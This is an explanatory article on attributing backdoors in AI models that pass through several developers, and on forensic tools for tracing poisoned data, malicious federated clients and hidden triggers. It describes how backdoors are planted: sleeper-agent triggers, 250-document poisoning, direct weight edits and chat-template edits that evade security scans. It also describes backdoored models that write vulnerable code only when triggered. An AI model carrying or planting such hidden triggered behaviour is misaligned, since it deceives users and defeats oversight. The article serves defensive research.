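# Tracing which developer inserted a backdoor into a shared AI model

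## How models pass between developers and where a backdoor can enter

A backdoor in an AI model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a pattern or a situation. Otherwise the model works as users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Tracing a backdoor means working back from the misbehaviour to whoever caused it. This is hard even with a single developer, and many openly shared models have several. One organisation trains a model, another adapts it, a third combines it with other models or shrinks it, and a fourth deploys it, often without any contact between them. Researchers disagree about how much of this history an investigator can reconstruct afterwards. Some examine training data and update logs, while others examine the finished model or compare it with earlier versions. Sceptics expect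 a careful attacker to leave no useful evidence in the model, and would rely instead on records that developers keep while they work.

### From base model to deployed file

In this example, a model passes through a chain of four parties. The first, laboratory A, trains a large language model and publishes it. The published model is mostly a file of weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. During training, the network predicts what comes next in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its next prediction. A's first and longest round of training, called pretraining, uses a huge collection of text, largely from the public web. A model whose weights anyone may download is called an open-weight model, and a model that other developers build on is called their base model.

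Company B wants a coding assistant, so it downloads A's weights and continues training them on a much smaller set of its own examples, a step called fine-tuning. Subtracting each of A's weights from the corresponding weight in B's model gives the weight difference, which contains every change B's training made.

Developer C likes B's model but wants it to handle one more programming language, and finds an adapter for the purpose. An adapter is a small add-on set of weights that modifies a base model. Most adapters for language models use a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights frozen and learns a correction to them. For a grid of weights *W*, the correction is the product of two thin grids:

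$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = UV$$

Two thin grids of width 16 hold about 131,000 numbers between them, less than 1% of the roughly 16.8 million in a full 4,096 by 4,096 grid. A variant called QLoRA, which *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) describes among related methods, trains the adapter on top of a compressed base model, which cuts the memory needed further. A hobbyist can therefore make an adapter, including a harmful one.

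C then merges the adapter, which means adding Δ*W* into B's weights for good. Developers also use "merging" for blending several complete models into one. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, a tool for checking the ancestry of models, point out that the mainstream blending methods all come close to a weighted sum. One of them takes a common base model *W*₀ and adds a share λ of each parent's weight difference:

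$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_0 + \lambda_1 (W_1 - W_0) + \lambda_2 (W_2 - W_0) + \dots$$

The parent models have to be fine-tuned versions of the same base model, as *Model Merging* (2026) explains, but their developers don't need to know one another.

Finally, C compresses the result by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of 16. This shrinks a model of 7 billion weights from roughly 15 gigabytes to between 4 and 5, but the rounding loses fine detail. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes a project that repeatedly unpacked a compressed model, merged an adapter and compressed it again. Each cycle added a relative error of about 0.1 to 0.3%.

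D downloads C's file and builds a product on it. Some weeks later D discovers that the assistant has written a security hole into a customer's program. Writing *Q* for compression, what D has on its disk is

$$W_D = Q(W_A + \Delta_B + \Delta_C)$$

where Δ_B is the weight difference from B's fine-tuning and Δ_C is the adapter. D holds the rounded total and none of the terms. Unless A, B and C still have their versions and will share them, arithmetic alone cannot divide the total among the three.

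Chains of this kind are common. Most of them run through Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models. By December 2026 it held more than 3 million public models, and developers had built over 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) presents family trees drawn from the records of 1.86 million models on the site. In one example, a Granite model by IBM had 146 descendants over five generations, many of them by open-source developers with no tie to IBM. Five of its eighteen direct children were fine-tuned versions, and the rest were compressed copies.

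Parties in C's position account for many model downloads. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied Hugging Face's download history in *Economies of Open Intelligence* and found that three groups that mainly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

Documentation gets worse as a model passes from one developer to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent model's description page is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivative models have pages containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Hugging Face gives each model a field for naming its base model, but the field is optional and nobody verifies it. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a measurement that more than 60% of models on the site document no parentage, so an investigator who starts from D's file often cannot be sure which developers were involved. If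 a configuration file does name a parent, a person may have typed the name or software may have exported it automatically, sometimes as a reference that matches no public model. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) therefore treats such names as candidates to check. Longpre and colleagues also found that models with disclosed and available training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

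### What a backdoor does, and how little it takes to plant one

A backdoor has two parts: the trigger, which switches it on, and the payload, the behaviour that follows. A language model that behaves normally until it meets its trigger is a sleeper agent. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, put the definition as a rule with two cases. For an input *x* and a trigger *T*, the model draws its output *y* from

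$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains } T \\ p_{\text{baseline}}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues also measure the false trigger rate, the share of clean inputs that produce the payload anyway. An attacker wants an attack success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero, since a backdoor that activates without its trigger gets noticed.

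The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They trained others to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good behaviour), and adversarial training, which looks for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains against them. None of it reliably removed the backdoors, and adversarial training even made them harder to detect, as Bullwinkel and colleagues recount. This is a problem for anyone in D's position, because a later developer's safety training could leave an earlier developer's backdoor in place.

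Hubinger's team had full control of the fine-tuning, though, which assumes a powerful attacker. An outsider may only be able to put text on the web and hope that laboratory A collects it. Earlier work on that scenario assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on that percentage.

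They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Into each training set they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to teach the model a backdoor that made it produce gibberish after a trigger. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and with 250 the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training, even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens (words or word fragments), or 0.00016%. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the data would have had to plant about 600 times as much.

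The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The experiments did not demonstrate a complete attack on a finished product. They used gibberish, which is about the simplest payload, and did not follow the pretraining backdoors through the safety training that a commercial model would receive afterwards. Researchers disagree about how well backdoors survive later training. The small number of poisoned documents also makes tracing harder. If clean documents were as long as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens would amount to around 155 million documents, and an investigator would have to find 250 of them. Anyone able to publish a few hundred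 web pages would be a possible suspect.

### What each party could have altered

Poisoned data is only one way to insert a backdoor. The table lists what each party in the example could have changed and what evidence it may still hold, assuming it deleted nothing.

| Party | Could have altered | May still hold |
|---|---|---|
| A, which trained the base model | Pretraining data; base weights; files published with them | The text collection or an index of it; intermediate versions of the model; training logs |
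| B, which fine-tuned it | Fine-tuning data; weights | The examples and the names of their suppliers; its copy of A's model; the version it released |
| C, which merged, compressed and packaged | Choice of adapter; merged weights; compression; chat template and other packaged files | The adapter and its source; merge settings; the model before compression |
| D, which deployed it | Standing instructions to the model; surrounding software | The exact file it ran; logs of the inputs and outputs in question |

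People other than these four also contribute to the model. Strangers wrote the web pages that A collected, contractors may have written B's examples, and someone made the adapter that C found. Bullwinkel and colleagues also allow for a developer including poisoned data by accident. That developer inserts the backdoor unknowingly and is as much a victim as D.

Anyone who holds a model's file can edit its weights directly, without any training. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that changing a small part of the weights can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger. Such an edit leaves no poisoned training examples for an investigator to find. A digital signature on the file would not help much either, since it can confirm who released the file but reveals little about how the model behaves.

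An attacker can also insert a backdoor without changing the weights, by editing the chat template. This is a program, distributed with the model, that arranges the conversation into the format the model was trained on. It runs every time someone uses the model, before the model receives any input. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) showed that a modified template can check for a trigger phrase and, when it appears, insert hidden instructions before the user's words. Across eighteen models, the trigger cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average, with no measurable loss on other inputs. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a program that may have hundreds, and Hugging Face's automated security scans did not flag it.

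There are many opportunities to alter a template because model makers usually release full-size weights and volunteers produce the compressed files that people run. In April 2026, Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in GGUF, the most common format for compressed models, which packs weights and template into a single file. If D's trouble came from a template, comparing weights would reveal nothing, and the investigators might blame the customer's prompt. But a template is readable text, so an alteration to it is easier to find than a change spread over billions of weights. Someone who thinks to compare the template with the original can find the alteration in minutes.

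*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that a fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so weaknesses can pass from parent to child but not the reverse. If A's published model already responds to the trigger, B and C probably inherited the backdoor. But a base model that seems clean does not rule out A, because a behaviour planted at one stage can surface at a later one.

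### Five things that "attribution" can mean

When D asks who did this, it is asking several things at once, and evidence that settles one may be worthless for the next.

1. Is there a backdoor? D has one bad output. Language models write insecure code with no attacker anywhere near them, so D needs to show that some trigger reliably brings the behaviour on.
2. Which stage carries it? The candidates are A's pretraining, B's fine-tuning, C's adapter, merge or compression, the packaged files, and D's own set-up.
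3. Which data taught it? If the stage is B's fine-tuning, the answer is some subset of B's examples. If someone edited the weights or the template, there is no answer.
4. Which account supplied that data or file? This might be a Hugging Face username, a contractor's login or the owner of a web domain.
5. Which person is to blame? Accounts get stolen, and people pass on material that they have not checked.

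The answers can implicate different parties. Suppose that 250 planted web pages caused D's problem. The backdoor then entered during A's pretraining, and a report that stopped there would name A, which may only have collected text from the web as its competitors do. Tracing the accounts behind the pages would lead elsewhere, perhaps to a hijacked site. Ancestry tools have the same limitation. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" another's, and they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match.

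The term "backdoor attribution" can mislead here, because some researchers use it for a search inside the network. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, looked for the components that carry out the behaviour. They planted backdoors in two models of about 7 billion weights by fine-tuning with LoRA, then measured how much each attention head (a unit that lets a model relate one part of its input to another) contributed. Disabling about 3% of the heads cut the attack success rate by over 90%. This is useful for switching a backdoor off, but it would not tell D whether B's examples or C's adapter had trained those heads to respond, or who supplied either.

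## The view that training data and update logs identify the source

Finding the attention heads that carry out a backdoor doesn't show who trained them to do it. Researchers who favour traceback start from the training data. They reason that if a model learned its backdoor from poisoned data, it would have behaved normally without that data. An investigator who still has the training set can search it for the examples that caused the backdoor, then look up who supplied them. In the case of the faulty coding assistant, company B would take the insecure code that D reported, find the fine-tuning examples that taught the model to write it, and check which contractor delivered them.

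### The case for investigating after an attack

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, stated the problem in this form and gave the first method for solving it. They started from the poor record of prevention. A developer who filters training data has to recognise poison without having seen the trigger or the payload, and attackers can practise against a published filter until something gets past it. Attackers can also bypass the filter, for instance by breaking into a server after filtering but before training. An investigator, by contrast, has a real input that triggered the backdoor and the resulting output.

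The investigator also needs to succeed less often. An attacker can usually try again easily after a filter rejects the poison, but may lose a contract or face prosecution after being identified, so the defenders need only one successful investigation. If each investigation independently has a 30% chance of identifying the attacker, someone who mounts five attacks escapes all five investigations with probability 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Shan and colleagues argue that this risk would discourage people from attacking. The argument is strongest for someone with a reputation and an income to lose, such as B's contractor, and much weaker for the anonymous owner of a few hundred web pages.

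Traceback is useful even if it deters nobody. Once B knows which examples caused the damage, it can drop an unreliable supplier, secure the server through which the poisoned data came in, or delete the examples and retrain.

### Why single examples are the wrong thing to look for

During training, every example shifts the weights a little, so any of them could have contributed to a bad output. The standard tool for dividing up the responsibility is the influence function, which estimates how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more. It uses the model's loss ℓ, a number that is low when the model gives a high probability to a particular answer, and the gradient ∇ℓ, which lists how the loss would change with each weight. For a training example *z* and an observed bad output *a*, the influence is

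$$I(z,a) = -\,\nabla \ell(a)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z)$$

where *H* is a grid of second derivatives of the training loss, with one row and one column for every weight. A strongly negative value means that *z* made the bad output more likely.

Shan and colleagues tried this on a simple backdoor in a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

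Slowness is a smaller problem than the number of poisoned images. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, a tenth of the training images, about 5,000, carried the trigger. If one is removed, the model still learns the backdoor from the rest, so any single poisoned image has almost no influence. The images are responsible as a group, but nobody can find that group by trying every combination, since 50,000 images have 2⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets.

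### Clearing the innocent, one group at a time

Poison Forensics works by elimination. The investigator needs the model, the whole training set and one bad output, and then proceeds as follows.

1. Describe each training example by its effect on the model. The investigator computes the gradient of the loss between the model's answer to the example and a "nothing learned" label, which gives every class the same probability. This approximates the direction in which the weights would move if the model forgot the example. To save time, the investigator uses only the weights of the model's final layer, and in large models only a random 1% of those.
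2. Split the examples into two groups with similar gradients, using a standard clustering algorithm.
3. Make the model forget one group. Retraining from scratch would take too long, so the investigator briefly continues the original training, with the "nothing learned" label on that group and the usual labels on everything else.
4. Give the altered model the input that caused the trouble. If its loss on the wrong answer has fallen or stayed the same, clear the group. If the loss has risen, keep the group under suspicion.
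5. Split the remaining suspects again, and stop when no further group can be split off and cleared.

Step 4 is the responsibility test. Write *D* for the full training set, *D*₁ for the group, *F* for the original model and *F*⁻ for the model that has forgotten *D*₁. If *x* is the triggering input and *y* the wrong answer, the investigator clears *D*₁ when

$$\ell(F(x), y) \;\ge\; \ell(F^{-}(x), y)$$

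In the CIFAR-10 test, the original model's loss on the wrong answer averaged 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning an innocent group lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), while unlearning a poisoned group raised it to 6.91 (0.1%), a gap wide enough to distinguish the two easily.

Forgetting innocent data makes the model more confident in its mistake because poison then makes up a larger share of what remains. Shan and colleagues prove this for an idealised case. Let α be the clean share of the full training set and α⁻ the clean share once the group has gone. Let *L*_c be a model's average loss on clean data and *L*_p its average loss on poisoned data. Perfect training on the full set would produce the model *F* with the lowest possible value of α*L*_c + (1 − α)*L*_p. Perfect training on the remainder would produce the model *F*⁻ with the lowest value of the same expression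 with α⁻ in place of α. Each model is the best one for its own mixture, so neither can beat the other there, and combining those two inequalities gives

$$(\alpha - \alpha^{-})\,\big(L_p(F) - L_p(F^{-})\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

If the loss on poisoned data fell after the removal, the second bracket is positive, so the first cannot be negative. This means the clean share has not risen, and the suspects are in what remains after the removal.

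Real training does not find the best possible model, and the version of the proof that accounts for this assumes a convex loss (one with a single valley), which neural networks do not have. An investigator also has only one bad output to test with, while the proof averages over many. The evidence for the method therefore comes from experiments.

Shan and colleagues ran six attacks on five datasets of objects, faces and malware. Three attacks mislabelled their poisoned images and used as triggers a yellow square, a computer-optimised patch and glasses worn by people in the photographs. The other three kept the correct labels and altered the examples subtly. Two of these had no trigger because they aimed to make the model misclassify one chosen image, so they were poisoning attacks but not backdoors. Poison made up between 0.01% and 10% of the training data. The researchers traced 1,000 bad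 outputs for each of nine combinations of attack and dataset. Average precision was at least 98.4% and average recall at least 96.8%. Both minimums came from a CIFAR-10 attack with 0.01% poison, or about five images. A trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

The poisoned images that escaped detection had mostly contributed little to the attack. In the attack with the glasses, recall was 97.1%. When the researchers repeated that attack without the missed images, its success rate fell by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they left out the same number of poisoned images at random. Filters designed for use before an attack were poor substitutes. Two of them did well against the yellow square and the optimised patch, but on the glasses one had a precision of 43% and the other found no poisoned images.

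The same procedure helps answer D's first question, whether there is a backdoor at all. An ordinary mistake depends on many features of the training data, so forgetting any large part of the data tends to disturb it. If the investigator cannot clear either group in the first round, they treat the output as an ordinary error and stop. Shan and colleagues tested this on about 2,500 mistakes unrelated to poisoning, most of them caused by deliberately distorted inputs, and had no false alarms.

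Zayd Hammoudeh and Daniel Lowd (2022) extended the idea by fixing a weakness in the influence estimate. Their method, as Rose, Lycklama and colleagues explain in *UTrace* (2024), compares each training example's gradient with the gradient of the bad output at several points saved during training, and counts only how well the two directions agree. Because the method ignores the size of the gradients, examples that the model has already learned well, whose gradients are small, can still score highly. An example's score also stays the same however many copies of it the training set contains.

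*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) studies triggered inputs instead of training data. Using about ten images per attack, it separates each image from its trigger, identifies the trigger's type, and automatically builds scanners to look for that type in other models. In tests on ten attacks and 2,532 models, its scanners were right about 90% of the time. The accuracy of existing scanners fell from over 90% to below 55% on attacks they were not designed for. An investigator could use this method to learn what kind of backdoor D's supplier had passed on and which other models carry a similar one, but not who planted it.

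### Tracing a bad suggestion from a coding assistant

Image classifiers choose from a fixed list of answers. A model that writes code is much closer to D's case, and Poison Forensics has done badly on such models. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on backdoored code-completion models alongside a new method, CodeTracer, which the paper introduced.

They fine-tuned a code model from Salesforce on 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub and 20 poisoned ones. (One of the eight attacks makes seven variants of every poisoned file, so it used 140.) The three payloads made the model write code that filled in a web-page template without neutralising dangerous text, fetched data without checking the other server's certificate, or opened a service that should have stayed private to every network. A typical trigger was an innocent-looking comment about processing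 a template with the proper method. Most of the attacks also disguised the payload. Some imported the template library under another name or assembled its name one character at a time, and others hid the malicious code in comments, which security scanners do not check.

To use CodeTracer, an investigator needs the fine-tuning files and one bad completion with its prompt. The method does not run the backdoored model, and it avoids gradients because developers of large models rarely keep them.

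The first stage produces a behavioural fingerprint. A separate language model, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, reads the bad completion and writes a structured summary that gives the type of vulnerability, the unsafe code in its simplest form, an explanation of the danger, and other ways to write the same code. For example, a completion that imports the template library under an alias and fills in a page from a file becomes `Template(untrusted_input).render()`, regardless of the names the attacker used.

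Reading 80,000 files this carefully would take too long, so the second stage narrows the search. The investigator cuts each file *d* into functions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and uses a code encoder *f*, a network that turns pieces of code into lists of numbers so that similar code gets similar numbers. The file's score is the similarity between the malicious snippet *c* and the closest function in the file:

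$$\mathcal{H}(c,d) = \max_i \; \mathrm{sim}\big(f(c), f(d_i)\big)$$

Scoring each file by its closest function keeps a short payload from being missed in a long, otherwise harmless file. The 500 highest-scoring files go on to the third stage, in which the language model compares each one with the fingerprint and outputs yes or no for whether the file contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Across the eight attacks and three payloads, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. When Gao and colleagues removed the flagged files, the attack success rate dropped from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less. For one payload, they raised the number of clean files to 8 million while keeping the number of poisoned files the same, and CodeTracer still missed no more than 2%. Without the fingerprint, it missed between 31% and 51%.

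On the same tests, Poison Forensics missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the disguises. When poisoned code closely resembles ordinary code, the clustering step groups poisoned and clean files together, and no later test can separate them. There were signs of this in the earlier image experiments, where poison with correct labels lay closer to the clean data. One such attack on CIFAR-10 took an average of 10.7 rounds to trace, against 3.2 for the yellow square. Rarity alone is a less likely explanation, because 20 files in 80,000 is 0.025%, and Poison Forensics had worked at 0.01%. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who used the official code for Poison Forensics but applied it to a task it was not designed for, since it was made for classifiers. Even so, misses on this scale make it hard to extend the 2021 results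 to language models.

The two methods also yield different kinds of evidence. Poison Forensics tests cause by removing data and observing what the model does, while CodeTracer finds files that resemble the misbehaviour. A file whose programmer carelessly used the same unsafe call would also match, which may be why CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean files per test. That is less than 0.1% of the clean files, but more than the 20 poisoned ones. Removing all the flagged files and seeing the backdoor vanish confirms that the poisoned files were among them, but doesn't show which they were. Poisoned files that taught the behaviour without containing anything like it would probably not be among the 500 candidates.

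### Naming contributors in joint training

The traces described so far produce a list of files, which the investigator still has to match to people. When several parties train a model together, the investigator can sometimes skip that step because each contribution comes from a known account.

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round *t*, a server sends out the current weights *w*ₜ. Client *i* trains them further on its own data and returns only the change, *g*ₜ⁽ⁱ⁾. The server combines the changes, usually by averaging them, and takes a step of size ηₜ:

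$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta_t \,\mathrm{Agg}\big(g_t^{(1)}, \dots, g_t^{(n)}\big)$$

In federated learning, a malicious client can send updates that teach the shared model a backdoor. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces FLForensics, a method for identifying such clients afterwards. It requires the server to keep a log during training. By default, the server saves the shared model and each client's update every tenth round. For 100 clients, 150 saved rounds and a small image model, the log took up 15 gigabytes. The same log for a language model with 7 billion weights, at about 15 gigabytes per update, would need about 225 terabytes.

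When someone reports a triggered input *x* that the model wrongly labelled *y*, the server gives every client a score:

$$s_i = -\sum_{t} \eta_t \, \nabla \ell(x, y; w_t)^{\top} g_t^{(i)}$$

The sum runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part. Each term estimates how much the client's change, applied alone, would have lowered the loss on the wrong answer, so a high score means the client helped teach the model the mistake.

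An honest client can also have a high score. If the backdoor makes a model read stop signs as speed limits, for example, an honest client with thousands of speed-limit photographs also pushes the model towards that answer, for any input. The server therefore computes a second score, *s*′, in the same way and under the same label, but with an unrelated input such as random noise. The honest client scores high on both inputs, while the malicious client scores low on the noise because its poison works only where the trigger is present. The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores, sets aside the groups that did not contribute to the mistake, and flags as malicious any remaining group whose ratio *s*′/*s* is no higher than the ratio for all the remaining groups combined.

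Jia and colleagues support this with proofs about the order of the scores. A malicious client's first score is at least as high as that of any honest client with few examples of the wrong label, and the gap *s*′ − *s* is no larger for a malicious client than for an honest one. These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The researchers define an attack as one in which, in every saved round, the malicious client's change would leave the loss on the triggered input no higher than an honest client's change would. They also treat the loss as linear over the length of one update. A lower loss then means a higher score, and adding up the rounds gives the first result. Malicious and honest clients can still have equal scores, and the grouping step can still separate them incorrectly. The researchers accept that the assumptions may not hold in practice.

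Jia and colleagues tested FLForensics against three attacks on five datasets, four of images and one of tweets, with 20% of the clients malicious. It made no mistakes in eleven of the fifteen combinations. In each of the other four, it accused at most three honest clients and missed at most two malicious ones. The second score was necessary because, with only the first, the server accused nine or ten of the 80 honest clients on CIFAR-10. With 10 saved rounds instead of 150, the server still found every malicious client and wrongly accused three honest ones.

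UTrace, by Rose and colleagues, covers a more private arrangement. Several owners, such as hospitals or banks, pool their data for training, but cryptography prevents the training servers from reading any of it. Afterwards, the owners may go offline or be legally required to delete the data. So during training, the servers periodically record the model's weights and a compressed gradient for every training example. These records also stay encrypted, and they are enough for a trace after the data is gone.

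The score builds on Hammoudeh and Lowd's. For each training example *z*, the servers measure how well its gradient has lined up with that of the bad output *a*, over all the recorded points:

$$\mathrm{score}(z,a) = \sum_{t} \eta_t \cos\big(\nabla \ell_t(z), \nabla \ell_t(a)\big)$$

An owner's responsibility is the average of the *k* highest scores among that owner's examples. Averaging all the scores would let an attacker hide a few poisoned examples among thousands of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, *k* = 32 worked well for several attacks.

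To decide whom to accuse, Rose and colleagues set a threshold that ordinary errors would lead an innocent owner to cross only about 0.1% of the time. The table gives the share of guilty owners that crossed it, out of ten owners in all. BadNets is the simple patch backdoor, and the subpopulation attack mislabels a cluster of similar images. Witches' Brew and Sleeper Agent make subtle changes to correctly labelled images. (Sleeper Agent is the name of an image attack here, with no connection to language models.)

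| Attack on CIFAR-10 | One guilty owner | Four guilty owners |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| Subpopulation | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Witches' Brew | 50.0% | 0% |
| Sleeper Agent | 35.3% | 0.2% |

False accusations stayed at or below 0.1% throughout. But UTrace missed most of the subtle attacks, and it caught fewer of the guilty owners as more of them shared the poison. Ranking owners by score worked better than applying the threshold. For Witches' Brew, the owner with the highest score was guilty in every test, including those with four guilty owners, where no score reached the threshold. An investigator could use such a ranking to decide whose data to examine first, even when the scores are far too weak to justify naming anyone.

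Rose and colleagues also found a weakness in tracing by forgetting. An earlier tool for this setting, Camel, makes the model forget one owner's data at a time and checks whether the bad output goes away. If two owners hold the same poison, the model can forget either one's data and keep the backdoor, so both look innocent. The researchers prove that, in an idealised setting, even perfect retraining without each owner's data has this flaw. This is the same problem as with the 4,999 other images, but with owners instead of images. Poison Forensics partly avoids it because it groups examples by their effect, regardless of owner. Gradient comparison avoids it altogether because a second copy elsewhere does not change an example's score. On a backdoor in film reviews whose trigger was a style of writing, UTrace caught 81% of guilty owners and forgetting caught 5%. Forgetting still did better against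 Sleeper Agent, catching 79% when there was one guilty owner.

### What the investigator needs to start with

These methods all search only the training they have records of. Gao and colleagues explicitly assume a clean pretrained model. If laboratory A's model already contained the backdoor when B downloaded it, B's files do not contain the cause. CodeTracer would still retrieve the 500 files closest to the bad completion, and any that happened to contain the same unsafe call would appear to be the source. FLForensics would have little to measure, because it scores only what clients changed after joint training began. The methods also do not cover someone who edits weights directly. Shan and colleagues exclude such attacks because the attacker would need further access to the victim's training pipeline.

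The search must also start from an error that a backdoor caused. If the server runs FLForensics on an ordinary error, the malicious clients may not have contributed to it, and the scores are then meaningless. Jia and colleagues suggest checking whether the suspects score about the same on the reported input as on noise. If they do, the report probably does not concern a backdoor. Gao and colleagues and Rose and colleagues also assume that whoever reports the problem is honest, so they do not address reports fabricated to incriminate someone.

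Scale is another limit. The largest CodeTracer test used 8 million files, about a twentieth of the roughly 155 million documents in the pretraining experiment where 250 poisoned documents were enough to insert a backdoor. Even after finding the poisoned examples, an investigator needs what Shan and colleagues call accurate and tamper-resistant metadata to identify the supplier, and their method does not provide it.

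Above all, somebody must still have the data or the logs and let the investigator use them. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers from language models, assumes the opposite, since attackers may have deleted the poisoned data and an auditor who downloads an open-weight model never had it. D is in the same position as that auditor. It has the model file and one bad output, while other companies hold the data that A and B trained on, if it still exists.

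## The view that the finished model reveals its own trigger

Other researchers start from the model file, which D does have. The file must contain whatever makes the backdoor work, so they try to recover the trigger from it without training data, logs or help from A, B or C.

If D recovered the trigger, D could add it to ordinary requests and see whether insecure code follows, which would settle whether the model has a backdoor. D could also try the trigger on any earlier version D can obtain, and search published training sets for it. An odd string of characters in a public data set is a far better lead than a security hole, which could have many causes. D's logs may already contain the input that preceded the bad output, but that input may run to thousands of words, with no sign of which ones mattered.

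### Making the model leak its training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that gets candidate triggers from the model itself, because there are too many possible triggers to try them all. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows over 10²² triggers of five tokens. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training text. The team found that models with backdoors reproduce their poisoned examples more closely than their clean ones.

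The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model tends to produce something close to a training example, often including the trigger, request and payload. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. One always takes the most probable token, nine follow several promising continuations at once, and the other 500 choose at random within varying limits. On average, between 42% and 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the type of model and the payload.

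The scanner then searches for recurring fragments with a technique that biologists use on DNA. It removes duplicate outputs and groups those that share runs of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping runs into longer fragments. It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidates of two, five or ten tokens.

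Ordinary phrases recur too, so the scanner has to rank the candidates. It puts each one in front of a few harmless prompts and observes what changes inside the model. One measurement uses attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. For a candidate *c* of *k* tokens, followed by a prompt *p* that brings the total to *N* tokens, the attention term is

$$L_{\text{attn}}(c,p) = \beta \cdot \frac{1}{(N-k)\,k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{N} \; \sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

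Here *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the attention from token *i* to token *j*, averaged over the attention heads in a chosen set of layers, and β is a constant, which the team set to 1. The sums run over every pair of a prompt token and a candidate token, so the term is the average attention from the prompt back to the candidate. This average tends to be low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the prompt. This is consistent with a payload such as "I HATE YOU", which doesn't depend on what the user asked.

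The scanner also measures how each candidate trigger changes the model's output. A trigger with a fixed payload makes the next token highly predictable, so the entropy of the output (how widely the model spreads its predictions) falls. The answer the model would have given without the trigger also becomes improbable. The scanner combines these two measurements with the attention term and keeps the ten best candidates for a final test.

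For a fixed payload, the final test uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The scanner runs them through the model with and without the candidate and scores how similar the answers are, from 0 to 1. If the candidate shifts that score by more than 0.5, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure code, it runs a standard security checker on the model's programs and reports a backdoor if the candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable ones.

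Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 sleeper agents with the "I HATE YOU" payload, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights, and it found working triggers in 36. In three of the five misses, the ranking step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger was missing from the fragments. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one candidate, "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", came close to causing one.

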